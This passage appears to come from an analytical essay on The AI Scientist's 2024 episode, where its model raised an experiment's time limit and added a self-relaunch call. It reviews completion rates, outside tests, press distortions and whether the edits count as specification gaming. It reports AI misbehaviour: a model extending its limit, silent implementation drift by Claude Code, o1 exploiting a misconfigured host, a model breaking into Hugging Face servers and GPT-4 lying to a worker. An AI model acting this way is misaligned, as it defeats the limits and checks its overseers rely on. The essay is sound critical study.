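Lu and colleagues had each model work through about fifty ideas per template. On the diffusion template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed experiments for 38 of 51 ideas, DeepSeek Coder for 32, Llama 3.1 405B for 21 and GPT-4o for 17. Counting out of 51 makes the code look a little worse than it was, because the 51 includes ideas that never got past the literature search. Llama rejected 20 of its ideas at that point. The table counts only the ideas that went forward.

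| Model | Diffusion | Language modelling | Grokking | All three | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 of 49 | 20 of 50 | 25 of 47 | 83 of 146 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 41 | 30 of 44 | 22 of 51 | 69 of 136 | 51% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 32 of 42 | 23 of 37 | 38 of 46 | 93 of 125 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 of 31 | 21 of 41 | 30 of 36 | 72 of 108 | 67% |
| All four | 108 of 163 | 94 of 172 | 115 of 180 | 317 of 515 | 62% |

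Even DeepSeek Coder, which had the highest completion rate, failed on about one idea in four. If an idea failed only when one of its experiments had used up all four attempts, the 198 failures involved nearly 600 unsuccessful repairs, plus an unknown number of successful ones. Lu and colleagues say the ideas were often too hard for the system to implement. Aider, which they considered a strong coding assistant for its time, had solved 18.9 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software.

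Claude and GPT-4o wrote the best papers but completed the smallest shares of their experiments, possibly because they tried harder ones. DeepSeek Coder's completion rate may also be inflated, since Lu and colleagues report that it often failed to use Aider's editing tools correctly. A failed edit leaves the script unchanged, so the script usually still runs.

The published counts do not separate crashes from time-outs, but a rough estimate from computing time implies that many of the failures were crashes. An average launch had 16 or 17 failed ideas and used 96 chip-hours in total. If each chip handled one idea at a time and every failed idea had timed out on four two-hour attempts, the failures alone would have taken about 132 chip-hours. The language-modelling template, where time-outs seem most likely, has the lowest completion rate, but mostly because Claude completed only 20 of 50 ideas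 there. The other three models together completed 61 percent there, the same as on the diffusion template.

A completed experiment could still contain bad code, and Lu and colleagues warn that such errors are difficult to catch. The script that filled nearly a terabyte with checkpoints may well have run without an error message. Completion rates therefore understate how often the models wrote bad code. These rates also cover the published runs, while the two screenshots probably come from earlier trials, which may have had a different failure rate.

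### Outside runs

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reported the first systematic outside test in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which they later published as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. They used GPT-4o and wrote their own template, a simple program that learns from 100,000 film ratings to predict what people will like. The research goal was to make the program use less energy. The system worked on twelve ideas, ten of its own and two the researchers had supplied as examples.

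Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors the model could not fix, and all five were the model's own ideas. Beel and colleagues observed that the model often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. One experiment that did run was supposed to compare four settings of a testing procedure, but the code kept the setting at 2 throughout. This produced no error for the harness to report, so nothing prompted a repair.

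Papoyan (2025), in *AI Scientist in Practice*, repeated the exercise on a laptop with GPT-4o, the same film ratings and a similar starting program. Three of eight experiments failed, which Papoyan defined as ending in a Python error that the code did not handle. The count therefore leaves out scripts that ran but did the wrong thing.

Together, the two studies recorded eight failures in twenty ideas, or 40 percent, close to the 49 percent for GPT-4o in the developers' runs. But the studies are not independent, because Papoyan wrote the report for a machine-learning course that Beel co-ran at the University of Siegen, and Beel's research group published it. Both studies also used one language model and one dataset, so they provide little evidence about the other three models or about larger experiments.

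A third published figure appears in *AIGS* (2024), which introduces a competing research system and gives The AI Scientist an experiment success rate of 44.8 percent. This is the developers' own result for GPT-4o (69 of 154 ideas, counting rejected ideas in the total), not a separate test result.

*Mechanist* (2026), written by the developers of another competing system, reports a more demanding test. Three systems had to design and run experiments to check the central claims of 16 recent papers about the inner workings of AI models. The AI Scientist came last, behind Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding assistant. It had trouble with unusual dataset layouts, missing software and the locations of model files. These problems used up its fixed budget, so many runs ended with only a minimal experiment. Much of the trouble was in fitting the model's code to an unfamiliar machine, whereas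 the Siegen failures came from the code itself.

### A user who ran into the time limit

None of the reports on these outside tests mentions a time-limit edit or a relaunch edit. The Siegen studies could hardly have found a time-limit edit, because their experiments were short and nothing prompts a model to change the limit if it never receives a time-out message. Beel and colleagues mention training times of about two minutes, so an experiment would have had to take about sixty times as long to reach the two-hour limit. Papoyan needed about three hours for an entire research cycle, including the writing.

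The sample is also too small to show much about the relaunch edit. If such an edit occurs once in 515 ideas, which would be one case in the published runs, the chance of seeing at least one in twenty ideas is 1 − (514/515)<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 percent. An edit that occurred in one idea in ten would still be absent from a sample of twenty about 12 percent of the time. The absence makes it unlikely that relaunch edits were routine with GPT-4o on this template, but it is compatible with almost any lower rate.

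Both Siegen studies found that the model changed the code very little between runs. Beel and colleagues' template had 6,260 characters, and the model added 529 on average in the first round and 21 in the fifth. A small edit can still be consequential, since changing the time limit from 7200 to 14400 adds only one character.

Oshima (2024), of the Japanese company Jizai, tried the language-modelling template with GPT-4o in the month of the release and described the results in a blog post. The model kept making ordinary errors, such as leaving out arguments and combining arrays of incompatible shapes. The graphics chip was also too slow, and the harness stopped some experiments at the 7,200-second limit.

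According to Oshima's notes, the baseline took an average of 486 seconds to train on Shakespeare, which the template does three times, and about 3,700 seconds on each of two larger bodies of text. The total was nearly two and a half hours. The unmodified script would have timed out if the harness had run it, so on this machine the model could time out without having made a mistake.

Oshima advised readers with the same problem to raise the limit from 7,200 seconds to 21,600. Oshima knew exactly what the limit was for and chose the same remedy as the model in the screenshot, with a larger increase. But Oshima was advising people about limits on their own machines. The post does not mention the model itself changing the limit.

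Oshima also warned that the system keeps installing new libraries during experiments. Lu and colleagues had reported only that it imported unfamiliar ones. If it installed them to fix failed imports, the installations were another by-product of ordinary debugging.

### How similar systems handled errors

Other research agents have also run unexpected commands while trying to fix errors. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model also writes and runs machine-learning experiments. The model sometimes ran operating-system commands on the host computer. A follow-up paper, *AgentRxiv* (2025), reports that it usually did so to install a missing library.

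The AI Scientist often wrote `exit()` into its code, a Python command that ended the whole research process, not just the experiment. The developers had to add a check to remove it. A system trying to keep itself running would not do this. The relaunch edit may be a similar mistake with the opposite effect, since in both cases a single line of experiment code affected the program beyond the experiment.

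*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) provides a closer comparison for the time-limit edit. It describes four attempts to have AI agents turn a research idea into a paper, three of which failed. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, while Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments on Modal, a cloud computing service.

One idea was to train an agent that plans by searching through possible futures in a learned model of its environment. The code was far too slow because the training loop passed whole batches of data to a planner designed for one input at a time. After an hour it had completed less than 1 percent of the required steps, and Modal's time limits then stopped it. Claude Code treated the long running time as an error and rewrote the training script around a simpler, standard method, dropping the search that the experiment was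 meant to test.

Claude Code shortened the run, as The AI Scientist's developers had wanted their own system to do, but the faster experiment tested the wrong question. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and also saw it after errors unrelated to time limits. An evaluation agent detected the change. The AI Scientist's harness had no such check after a repair, so if its model had cut down an experiment in the same way, the run would have counted as completed.

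In another of the four projects, the model repeatedly misdiagnosed errors. It needed a library for the card game Hanabi and kept choosing an outdated version. When a later error had nothing to do with the library, the model blamed the correct version and switched back to the old one. A model would make the same type of mistake if it raised a timer in the experiment script when the harness had stopped the run. Trehan and Chopra stress that their observations are qualitative and come from only four ideas, so they show that such repairs happen, but not how often.

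Newer agents make fewer of these basic errors. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code had no execution failures when it re-ran published studies, while OpenAI's Codex failed on 17.8 percent of tasks. Those agents had an easier job because they were given complete, working code and data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged their own code and ran heavy experiments without help, and failed mainly because of poor research judgement. The AI Scientist's developers still list errors in experimental code as a common failure of their newer version. The three papers they submitted to a workshop can't be used to estimate how common these errors are, because the developers selected them partly for having code that ran without errors, according to their 2026 article in *Nature*.

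### Careless edits and biased ones

The system made hundreds of unsuccessful repairs while producing the published results, so it is not surprising that one of its scripts restarted itself and another saved far too often. Neither edit gave the system a benefit that would call for an explanation other than coding errors.

The error rate is less useful for understanding the time-limit edit. A crash shows that code did not do what its writer intended, but in the screenshot the model carried out one of the two remedies it had listed, so the code seems to have matched the model's stated plan. Any mistake was in the diagnosis or the choice of remedy, which crash counts do not measure.

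A model that writes poor code can still favour one type of repair. If the time-limit edits were random blunders, some repairs after time-outs should have lowered the limit or changed something irrelevant. The developers report only extensions, but nobody would have picked out a lowered limit as an anecdote, because it would have produced just one more failed run among many.

The repair loop could produce a bias toward longer time limits even if the model had none. If the timer in the script is the one that stops the run, raising its limit removes the error, and the edit stays in the file. An irrelevant change leads to another time-out and another attempt. Repairs stop once the script finishes, so careless ones would tend to end with a longer limit.

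Counting the model's repairs after time-outs would help to separate these possibilities. If it raised the limit after 40 of 50 time-outs, it would have a strong tendency to do so, however often its code crashed for other reasons. If it did so after 2 of 50 and usually reduced the training, an occasional careless choice could explain the edit. The developers reported that the model raised the limit "in some cases", which fits either pattern, and the Siegen experiments were too short to produce the time-outs needed for this count.

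## How the press and commentators read the episode

Most people who discussed the edits in 2024 relied on the paper, the launch post or a summary of one of them, and had not read the prompt or compared the screenshots with the code. The summaries soon differed from the originals, mostly by describing a program that had rewritten itself to escape its limits.

### From the paper to the headlines

By 15 August 2024, two days after SiliconANGLE's report on the new system, the technology site Ars Technica had covered the edits. That day, stapp (2024) linked to the article on a computer security forum, in a thread that took the article's headline as its title, *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime*. The headline presents the extension as successful, although the paper describes the system as having "attempted" it. The headline also repeats the launch post's ambiguous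 phrase "its own code", which someone who read only the headline would probably take to mean the harness.

The first reply in the thread was a joke that the AI "thinks like managers and politicians", who move the goalposts when they have a problem to fix. Many later, more serious comments share the joke's assumption that the system knew what limit it was supposed to meet.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted the paper's sentences on the time limit in his newsletter, *Import AI 383*, under the label "Weird safety stuff" and added no interpretation (Clark, 2024). He left out the edit that made the system relaunch itself and spent most of the item on how it worked and how good its papers were.

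Other retellings added to the story. *The AI model arbitrarily changed its code to increase the time* (hi-tech.ua, 24 August 2024) credited the system with "unexpected self-editing abilities", although the developers had built it to edit code. Talk Android's undated *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations* says the system altered its "underlying code" inside a secure test environment. It omits the relaunch edit, the one that ran out of control.

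Commentators who had read the paper also changed details. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, quoted the safety passage at length in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (August 2024). The title comes from the company's name, which means "fish" in Japanese but sounds like the Hebrew word for danger. The table compares some of his and Talk Android's phrases with the paper's.

| Detail | The 2024 paper | Retelling | Source of the retelling |
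|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplied after the relaunch edit | Python processes | "new instantiations of itself" | Mowshowitz |
| What the system did to the time limit | Attempted to extend it | Edited the code "to remove" restrictions | Mowshowitz |
| What it did with unfamiliar libraries | Imported them | "downloading" them | Mowshowitz |
| Which code it changed | The experiment file, for the relaunch edit | "its own underlying code" | Talk Android |
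| Protection at the time | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | "secure testing environment" | Talk Android |

The most important misreading was that the AI had made copies of itself, a staple of writing about AI risk. Each new process was only a copy of `experiment.py`, which contained no language model and could not propose an idea or edit a file. The paper's wording encouraged the mistake, because Lu and colleagues wrote that the system had added "a system call to relaunch itself", and "itself" could mean either the script or The AI Scientist.

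"Downloading" may be right by luck, given Oshima's warning about installed libraries.

### An early case of resource-seeking

Mowshowitz described three of the behaviours as ways to get more computing time, more storage and more copies, all to write a science paper. He read this as instrumental convergence in a system with a harmless goal. He did not think this system was dangerous. He called the episode a "harmless toy example", which he said was the best kind because it gave a warning without doing any damage. Simeon, another commentator he quoted, also saw instrumental convergence in the agent's attempt to remove obstacles while pursuing a completely unrelated goal.

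This reading is appealing largely because the three behaviours seem to point in the same direction, so they look like a tendency even though any one of them might be an accident. But the developers had selected striking cases, and edits that use far too much of something are more striking than edits that use too little. The system also had a habit of shutting itself down with `exit()`, which nobody listed alongside the other three behaviours.

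The three listed behaviours also have less in common than they may appear to, because only the time-limit edit could have gained the system anything. For instrumental convergence, a resource is something an agent can use, and the system had no use for the checkpoints or the chain of scripts. The writer nostalgebraist, whose comparison of the screenshots with the released code is the main source on the timer, replied to Mowshowitz that the checkpoints were "just the AI being dumb" and expressed surprise that anyone needed to point this out.

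Mowshowitz also objected to how the team ran the model, regardless of why it made the edits. He recalled that people had once said they would not let AI systems write code on their own while connected to the internet, and now a team had done so with hardly any sandboxing. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term risks of technology, developed this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted. Sandberg said that developers exploring what a system can do will accept less safety in return for more ability. He saw nothing wrong with that while the risk is low, but he worried that they get used to it. Engineers had built computing infrastructure for capability first and found security very hard to add later. He feared that AI developers would build up the same "security debt" and begin to address it only after a serious disaster.

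The checkpoints support Sandberg's argument better than the time-limit edit does, because they would have filled the disk whatever the model had in mind.

### The junior engineer and the missing rule

Mowshowitz's post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and one commenter there compared the model to junior engineers. The commenter had seen them respond to a failing unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code works, by raising its time-out or changing what it checked. The commenter attributed this to misunderstanding, not deceit. The engineers think their job is to make the test pass, when it is to show that the code is correct, and the test is only one way of doing so. The model's explanations in the screenshots read to this commenter like the work of someone with a shallow grasp of the task who does the first thing that comes to mind.

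The commenter did not think this made the behaviour acceptable. In the commenter's view, a system that treats a human-made barrier as an obstacle to success will bypass it whether or not it understands what it is doing, and the result is "still misaligned behavior". The commenter disagreed with Mowshowitz about how much the episode proved, finding it concerning but not a clear-cut case of instrumental convergence in the real world.

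The comparison to an inexperienced engineer fits the time-limit screenshot well, since the model made the easier repair. It fits less well because even an inexperienced engineer knows that other people rely on tests as checks. The model's prompt did not mention a time limit, so the model had less reason to treat the limit as a check on its work.

In reply, Nostalgebraist agreed that the behaviours were not alarming and also denied that the model had broken any rule. He distinguished a limit that is a rule of the game from one that a player sets as part of playing. In a cooking contest, for example, the organisers' one-hour limit is a rule, but a contestant's oven timer is part of how that contestant cooks, so giving a cake ten more minutes in the oven is not cheating. On the available evidence, the timer in the experiment script looked like an oven timer.

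Nostalgebraist acknowledged that the unpublished script might have contained a note against changing the timer. Neither commenter discussed the case where the organisers enforced their one-hour limit by setting the oven timer themselves and told nobody. A contestant who reset it would have run over without cheating, but the contest would still not have ended on time. Both commenters would then be right, nostalgebraist about the contestant's conduct and the other about the outcome.

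The correction started an argument about who checks facts. One commenter complained that people who are pessimistic about AI rarely check claims that support their side and leave it to optimists. Another called this false and said they had begun drafting much the same correction, but stopped when they saw that nostalgebraist had already made the points. The correction spread far less widely than the story. It stayed in the comments under one post, and several later accounts show no sign that their writers had seen it.

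### How much the system understood

Sandberg was more cautious than Mowshowitz about calling the time-limit edit an example of instrumental convergence. He wrote that it depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do, and he asked whether anyone had measured its situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, an AI safety researcher, answered in effect that such models generally had poor situational awareness. He saw this as another reason to doubt the instrumental convergence reading, which he already found overconfident given how few details were public.

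The relaunch edit suggests that the model understood its setup poorly, since the edit duplicated what the harness already did. The time-limit edit suggests a better understanding only if the script's timer was what stopped the run. Even then, the model could have made the edit without knowing whose limit it was.

Sandberg also said that the misbehaviour sounded very similar to that of EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat began developing in the late 1970s. EURISKO searched for useful rules of thumb and could rewrite the rules that guided its own search. Lenat reported that one rule reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Sandberg concluded that self-modifying systems are hard to keep stable.

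The episode partly resembles what happened with EURISKO. EURISKO kept a score for each rule and gave high-scoring rules more influence, so a rule that inflated its own score would spread. The AI Scientist kept no such score for its repairs, so a relaunch edit on one idea could not make a relaunch on the next idea more likely. EURISKO also literally modified itself, whereas The AI Scientist was modifying an experiment.

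The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, recalled an old prediction by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had said that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their memory better, come to understand resources in general, then learn to seek power and finally to deceive. Davidad saw some comfort in agents that "jump straight to deception", because they are easier to catch, but less in the thought that they are easy to catch only because they are not yet skilled.

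His point about skill is sound, but the episode is a poor illustration of deception. Both screenshots show the model's explanation of what it was changing and why, written where the developers could read it. The edits were easy to spot because they were not hidden, so catching them does not show how easily the developers would have caught an agent that tried to conceal its changes.

### Alexander on why nothing seems scary

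A month after the release, the essayist Scott Alexander discussed the edits in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He was not alarmed. He relied on Jimmy Koppel, whom he described as the only person he could find who had looked into the matter in depth. According to Koppel, the coding assistant Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so a model that receives a time-out error will naturally offer to remove the time-out. Alexander concluded that the system was not really trying to get more resources and had "hacked itself" only in the weakest sense.

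Alexander was interested in how quickly the explanation had made the event boring. People used to say they would believe a machine was intelligent when it could hold a conversation, win at chess or work out what the pronouns in an ambiguous sentence refer to. Each time a machine did one of these things, people looked at the method, found search or statistics, and decided that the test had been a bad one. Alexander argued that people were now dismissing signs of danger in the same way. In 2010 the warning signs would have been an AI that lied to its users, did things its creators had not programmed and did not want, edited its own code to gain power, or hacked its way out of a test. By his count AI systems had now done all of these, and each case turned out to have a dull cause. He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape and copy themselves across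 the internet, but treats it as one more problem for the cybersecurity department. He wrote, "Nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He did not say that people were wrong to react this way, since nobody should have concluded from a crude chatbot of the 1960s that machines could think, but he argued that this reaction made it very hard to agree on a red line in advance.

The argument is strong, but the time-limit edit is a weak example of it. Once people understood how the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, they thought less of what winning required, but the machine had still won. The AI Scientist's model, however, probably never edited the program that ran it, so the item on the 2010 list remains unfulfilled, at least by this system. Alexander called it "not literally false" to say that the AI had edited its own code to remove its limitations, which was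 more than the screenshots supported. He also wrote in his summary that the system had failed to write a good paper in the allotted time, although the limit applied to a single experiment. Nostalgebraist had published a correction weeks earlier.

His other main example supports the thesis better. During a hacking test, OpenAI's model o1, nicknamed Strawberry, found that a fault in the setup had made its target unreachable. It then used a misconfigured part of the host system to get the file it needed. That model did reach something outside its assigned environment, and people still found the incident easy to dismiss.

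Koppel's explanation is also incomplete, because the loop explains why the model changed something after a time-out but not why it changed the time limit. If asking a model to fix an error were enough to produce that edit, the edit should appear after nearly every time-out. But the developers reported it only "in some cases", and in Trehan and Chopra's project Claude Code shortened the run instead.

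The best objection to Alexander's larger argument came from the essay's readers. One suggested that it had been a strategic error to frame the debate around "intelligence", a vague inner property, rather than effectiveness. People can answer whether a system can improve itself or help make a biological weapon, and the answer matters even if nobody finds the method impressive. Thresholds based on such abilities would still apply after someone explained how the system worked. Another reader replied that concrete terms also leave room for excuses. When a model breaks out of a time limit or opens files it should not have, people can still say that it was only solving the problem it had been given.

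That reply shows the problem with a line based on ability, since any competent programmer or coding assistant can change 7200 to 14400. A useful line would have to concern permission, for instance that a system must not change a limit its instructions mark as fixed. Such a line was possible in 2024, but nobody had drawn one for The AI Scientist.

In *What I'm Reading* (2024), a blogger who writes as Rad Geek responded to Alexander's suspicion that "intelligence" might be meaningless because it always seems to break down into unintelligent parts. Rad Geek agreed that moving the goalposts was a real problem, but argued that many complex concepts are meaningful even though their parts lack the distinguishing features of the whole. The same reasoning applies to danger, since a changed number in a script is harmless by itself but could still be one step in something harmful.

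Alexander's emphasis had changed by July 2026, when he wrote about a much more serious case. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of the company Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), he rejected the defence that the model was only doing what it was told, because "that's how misalignment was always going to work". In 2024 he had used a similar explanation to argue that nobody should get excited about The AI Scientist's edit. The two judgements are compatible because the later model got through an actual barrier and, as Alexander noted in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), had been told to use only the intended method.

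The reaction to that incident partly contradicts Alexander's 2024 prediction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had felt it "viscerally" and that the company had paused training. Alexander now wrote that people do start paying attention to a problem once it happens. But one reader who commented in July 2026 reacted as he had predicted, comparing the incident to a faulty car and an overactive air conditioner and saying that software had been going rogue since the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Another reader answered that the energy a car carries limits the damage it can do, whereas a capable model could affect any machine connected to the internet.

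### The developers' reading in 2026

The 2024 criticism had no visible effect on *AI Finds A Way*. Dharna and colleagues tell the story under the heading "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints". In their discussion, they cite it as a case in which a model can "lie or cheat to achieve its goals", alongside GPT-4 telling a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA.

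They checked the GPT-4 story against the technical report and corrected the press version, in which the model had thought of hiring a human by itself. They explain that researchers suggested the idea, supplied the account and typed the messages, and that the model came up with only the lie. The AI Scientist's story needed the same kind of correction, but they do not mention the wording of the prompt, the lack of any known rule against changing the timer, or the difference between the experiment script and the harness. Their own caption places the relaunch call in the experiment script, which supports the critics on that last point.

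They also explain the episode as a case of optimisation, in which a system that learns from a score finds ways to raise it that its designers did not foresee. They warn that an optimiser may find it more efficient to exploit the research infrastructure "than to conduct the research honestly". This explanation fits many of their other anecdotes, in which training rewarded the loophole. But in The AI Scientist's published runs, nothing rewarded editing the time limit, and a model could edit it to let an experiment finish without being dishonest.

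Many better-documented cases come from tests designed to see whether a model would misbehave. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out such tests and collected surprises from work with other aims. Nobody set up The AI Scientist to tempt it into changing a time limit, so its edits are a more interesting sign of what such systems do in ordinary use. The lack of a planned test also explains why nobody had written down in advance what the model was allowed to change.

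## Whether the edits count as specification gaming

No known rule prohibited the model from changing its time limit, but the edit could still be specification gaming. That term usually means following instructions as written while defeating their purpose, so one would expect it to occur where the instructions have gaps.

### What the definitions have in common

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything.

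*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already described much the same problem as "reward hacking", in which a designer's objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper gives the example of a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, and so closes its eyes. It adds that, from the robot's point of view, this is just how the environment works rather than a bug.

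When Lu and colleagues remark on the time-limit edit, they cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes. Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. In digital evolution, a program copies and varies candidate solutions and keeps those that score best on a fitness function, which stands in for what the researcher wants. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution often produces solutions that score well without doing what the researcher intended.

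One anecdote involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Researchers had capped the processor time that each candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These did no work, but they never reached the cap because they used no processor time. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors.

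The time-limit edit is closer to the deleted files than to the sleeping program, because it changed the limit from two hours to four, while the sleeping program left its cap alone. Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of a task's specification, so a time limit can belong to it. They point out that designers usually assume an agent cannot affect the specification of its own task. That assumption was unsafe for any timer in a file the model was told to edit.

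Newer work applies the idea to language models already in use. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. In one of their tests, a model must complete tasks described in separate files, one of which is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look for an answer to every task in the right basic format. A model that invents the missing answer without mentioning the empty file has gamed the test.

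| Source | What plays the part of the written objective | Must the system train on it? | Must the system intend to cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Any task specification, including the environment | No, though most of their examples come from training | No |
| Amodei and colleagues | A formal objective or reward function | Usually, since they focus on systems that learn | No |
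| Lehman and colleagues | A fitness function | Selection over generations takes the place of training | No |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | An evaluation function | No | No |

None of these definitions requires an intention to cheat, and evolution could not have one. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack. Many stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and neglected the game's real goal, but they "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The AI Scientist could therefore have gamed its task whether or not it meant to get around its developers.

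Training matters more, because nothing rewarded the model for lengthening its time limit while it worked on the published experiments. Someone who reserves "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for behaviour learned from a reward would have to exclude the edit. But usage varies. Dharna, Krakovna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation machinery, such as a test harness. The broader term suits The AI Scientist better, because there is no sign that the model altered its harness.

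### Four questions about each behaviour

All the definitions involve a written objective, a difference between that objective and what the designer wanted, and behaviour that exploits the difference. The AI Scientist had no score for its repairs, so the first question is what it was trying to achieve. The nearest thing to an evaluation function was whether the script finished or failed.

Whether the edits count as gaming also depends on whether the time limit was part of the task's rules and whether the system could tell. Raising the limit would have been plain disobedience if the prompt had called it fixed, and ordinary editing if the developers had not cared about it. Gaming is possible between these cases, when the developers care about something they have not written down.

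The other two questions are whether the edit helped to meet the stated goal and whether it defeated the designer's purpose. An edit has to do both to count as specification gaming, and one that only defeats the purpose is an ordinary failure.

| Behaviour | What was the system trying to achieve? | Was there a rule, and could the system tell? | Did it help meet the goal? | Did it defeat the designers' purpose? | Best description |
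|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limit edit | Get a timed-out run to finish | The developers had a limit, but the known prompt does not mention it | Only if the timer in the script had stopped the run | Yes, if it worked | Mild gaming or a failed repair |
| Relaunch edit | Start the next experiment | The prompt gave the number of runs but was less clear about who starts them | No | Yes | Misreading or coding error |
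| Checkpoints | Probably save progress | No known storage limit | No known benefit | Yes, by wasting storage | Wasteful code with a side effect |
| Unfamiliar libraries | Probably use ready-made functions | No known rule about libraries | Perhaps, if the import worked | Not clearly, though it added a security risk | Ordinary coding with a risk attached |
| Missing results folder | Get a crashed run to save its results | No rule; the developers had forgotten the folder | Yes | No | Correct repair |

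The folder repair shows why an edit shouldn't be judged by its form. Lu and colleagues attribute the system's unexpected outcomes to its "ability to arbitrarily edit the code", but the same ability let it add new plots and measurements that they welcomed. The model changed the script to clear an error both when it repaired the folder and when it responded to the time-out. The developers approved of the folder repair because they had forgotten to create the folder, and disapproved of the time-limit edit because they had chosen the limit, but the prompt contained neither fact.

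Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from Move 37, the surprising move that helped AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to the flipped Lego block. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Still, the model could have made a reasonable guess about which kind each of its two repairs was, because people rarely leave out a folder on purpose but usually have a reason for choosing a time limit.

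The checkpoints fit better under what Amodei and colleagues call negative side effects. An objective that covers only one part of the environment can leave an agent indifferent to the rest, so a robot told only to move a box may knock over a vase in its path. Similarly, the goal of finishing an experiment gave the model no reason to avoid filling a disk. The comparison is imperfect because the robot gains a little time by going straight through the vase, whereas saving a copy of the network after every step gained the model nothing and probably slowed the training.

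Too little is known about the unfamiliar libraries to say much more. Importing one would be suspicious if it got around a restriction, but the developers do not mention any list of permitted libraries.

The clearest case of gaming in the 2024 paper is the language-modelling ideas that leaked later text to the network. Lu and colleagues say these ideas, which are not among these five behaviours, "effectively cheat".

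### The time-limit edit

The time-limit edit is the strongest candidate for specification gaming among the five. The model had a slow experiment and a limit on how long it could run, and it changed the limit. This removed the obstacle but did not shorten the running time, which was the problem the developers cared about.

The lack of a rule is a weak defence, because designers often leave out the constraints that seem most obvious to them. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned to hold plasma in place inside a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. It used magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known to avoid this, but nobody had told the controller to. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without access to those coils. The developers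 of The AI Scientist may have thought it equally obvious that an experiment should fit its time limit.

The extra time was also substantial. With a four-hour limit, one attempt at one experiment could use about twice as much chip time as an average idea used in the published runs.

However, lengthening a limit is sometimes the right fix. Many limits exist to catch programs that have got stuck, not experiments that are working properly but need three hours. Oshima sensibly recommended a longer limit for people with slower chips. Cutting the work can do more harm, as it did when Claude Code dropped the method that Trehan and Chopra's experiment was meant to test. The AI Scientist's model had also been instructed to edit this file, and the error message it received included a number but not who had chosen it.

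The limit also did little to make the experiments' comparisons fair. Lu and colleagues report that the system struggled to control for running time, computation or network size. A run can finish in under two hours and still train for much longer than the baseline it is compared with. Since the limit was mainly there to save money, the case for calling the edits specification gaming depends largely on how much the developers minded paying for extra time.

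*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares a proxy, the measure an agent works towards, with the true objective. An edit games the task if it raises the proxy without increasing the true value to the designer.

*P* is 0 if the experiment times out and 1 if the script finishes. Suppose a finished result is worth 3 units to the developers and an hour beyond the original limit subtracts 1 unit. If a longer limit lets a three-hour experiment finish one hour past the original limit, *T* rises from 0 to 2, so the edit is a useful repair. If the extra hour subtracts 5 units instead, *T* falls to −2, and the same edit is gaming. The developers would prefer a faster experiment with an equally good result in both cases, but choosing a second-best repair is not in itself gaming.

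All this assumes that the edit worked. If it was the harness that stopped the run, raising a timer in the script left *P* at 0, and the edit did not meet even the literal goal. Whether it was attempted gaming depends on the model's intention, which the definitions leave out. The model's recorded aim was to deal with the time-out, which is also the aim of an honest repair.

The edit was mild specification gaming if the script's timer had stopped the run and the result was not worth the extra hours to the developers. Otherwise, it was probably a poor repair, though it may have been a reasonable one. The wording of the time-out message is slight evidence that the edit was a poor repair and had no effect.

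### The relaunch edit as a misreading

Amodei and colleagues also describe accidents in which the designer has specified the right objective and the system would behave correctly with perfect beliefs. The relaunch edit fits this description well. It was meant to start the next experiment, which the developers also wanted. The harness already starts every run, so a model with accurate information about it would have had no reason to add a line that did the same thing.

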